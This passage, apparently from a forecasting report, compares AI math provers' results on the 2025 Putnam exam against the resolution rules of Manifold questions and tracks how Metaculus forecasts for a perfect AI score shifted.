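| Result | Perfect score before 2026 | Top-100 score by the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver: 8 problems on the day, 12 later | No: four proofs were too late | Unclear: Lean checked the proofs, but no qualified grader did |
| Nomos 1: 87 points | No: lost 33 points | Unclear: depends on the grader's current work |
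| DeepSeekMath-V2 framework: 103 points | No: lost 17 points | Probably yes, if marks published later count |
| Seed-Prover 1.5: 11 problems | No: missed A5 | Unclear: Lean checked the proofs, but no qualified grader did |
| Numina-Lean-Agent: 12 problems | No: too late and too slow | No: announced on 20 January |

Nomos 1's result excited traders the most. After Nous Research announced a score of 87 points, one trader spent 3,500 units of play money on yes shares. The score was high enough, but the grader had once finished in the Putnam's top 200 and so resembles the software engineer in the example, unless they were also coaching students or setting problems.

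AxiomProver's eight Lean proofs from exam day are worth at least 80 points if the formal statements are correct, and anyone can check them. But the rules don't mention automatic checking, so a literal reading of the rule on graders gives the proofs no score until a qualified mathematician marks them. Another trader bought no shares in December and asked for this kind of evidence.

The DeepSeekMath-V2 framework has the strongest case for a yes, because official Putnam graders marked its solutions. It is still unclear whether its training data predated the exam, as required, and whether its marks count, since they probably became public only in 2026. A trader in the same discussion asked whether evidence could arrive after the end of the year. If it could, this question should resolve yes, even though the perfect-score question should resolve no for the same exam.

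### Forecasts of the next perfect score

The median Metaculus forecast for a perfect Putnam score moved about six months earlier after the 2025 exam. In November 2025 it was 10 March 2028, with 48 forecasters, according to the related questions listed beside qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), a question about the programming olympiad. By June 2026 it was 31 August 2027, with 50 forecasters. Between those two readings, the expected wait fell from about 28 months to 15.

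The forecasters still disagreed widely. In November, the range around the median ran from April 2026 to September 2034. In June, it ran from that month to December 2031. There were so few forecasters that a handful changing their minds could also have moved the median substantially.

The November forecast's median of March 2028 implies a slightly less than 50% chance before 2028, whereas Manifold traders put the chance at 81% at about the same time. The two sites' users may have had different views or different standards of proof in mind. Thin trading on Manifold could also explain part of the gap.

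If only a new exam can count, the June median of 31 August 2027 gives AI roughly even odds of achieving the required score on the 5 December 2026 exam, because the next Putnam after that is in December 2027. Those odds are high for a score that, according to the MAA, no student achieved in 2025.
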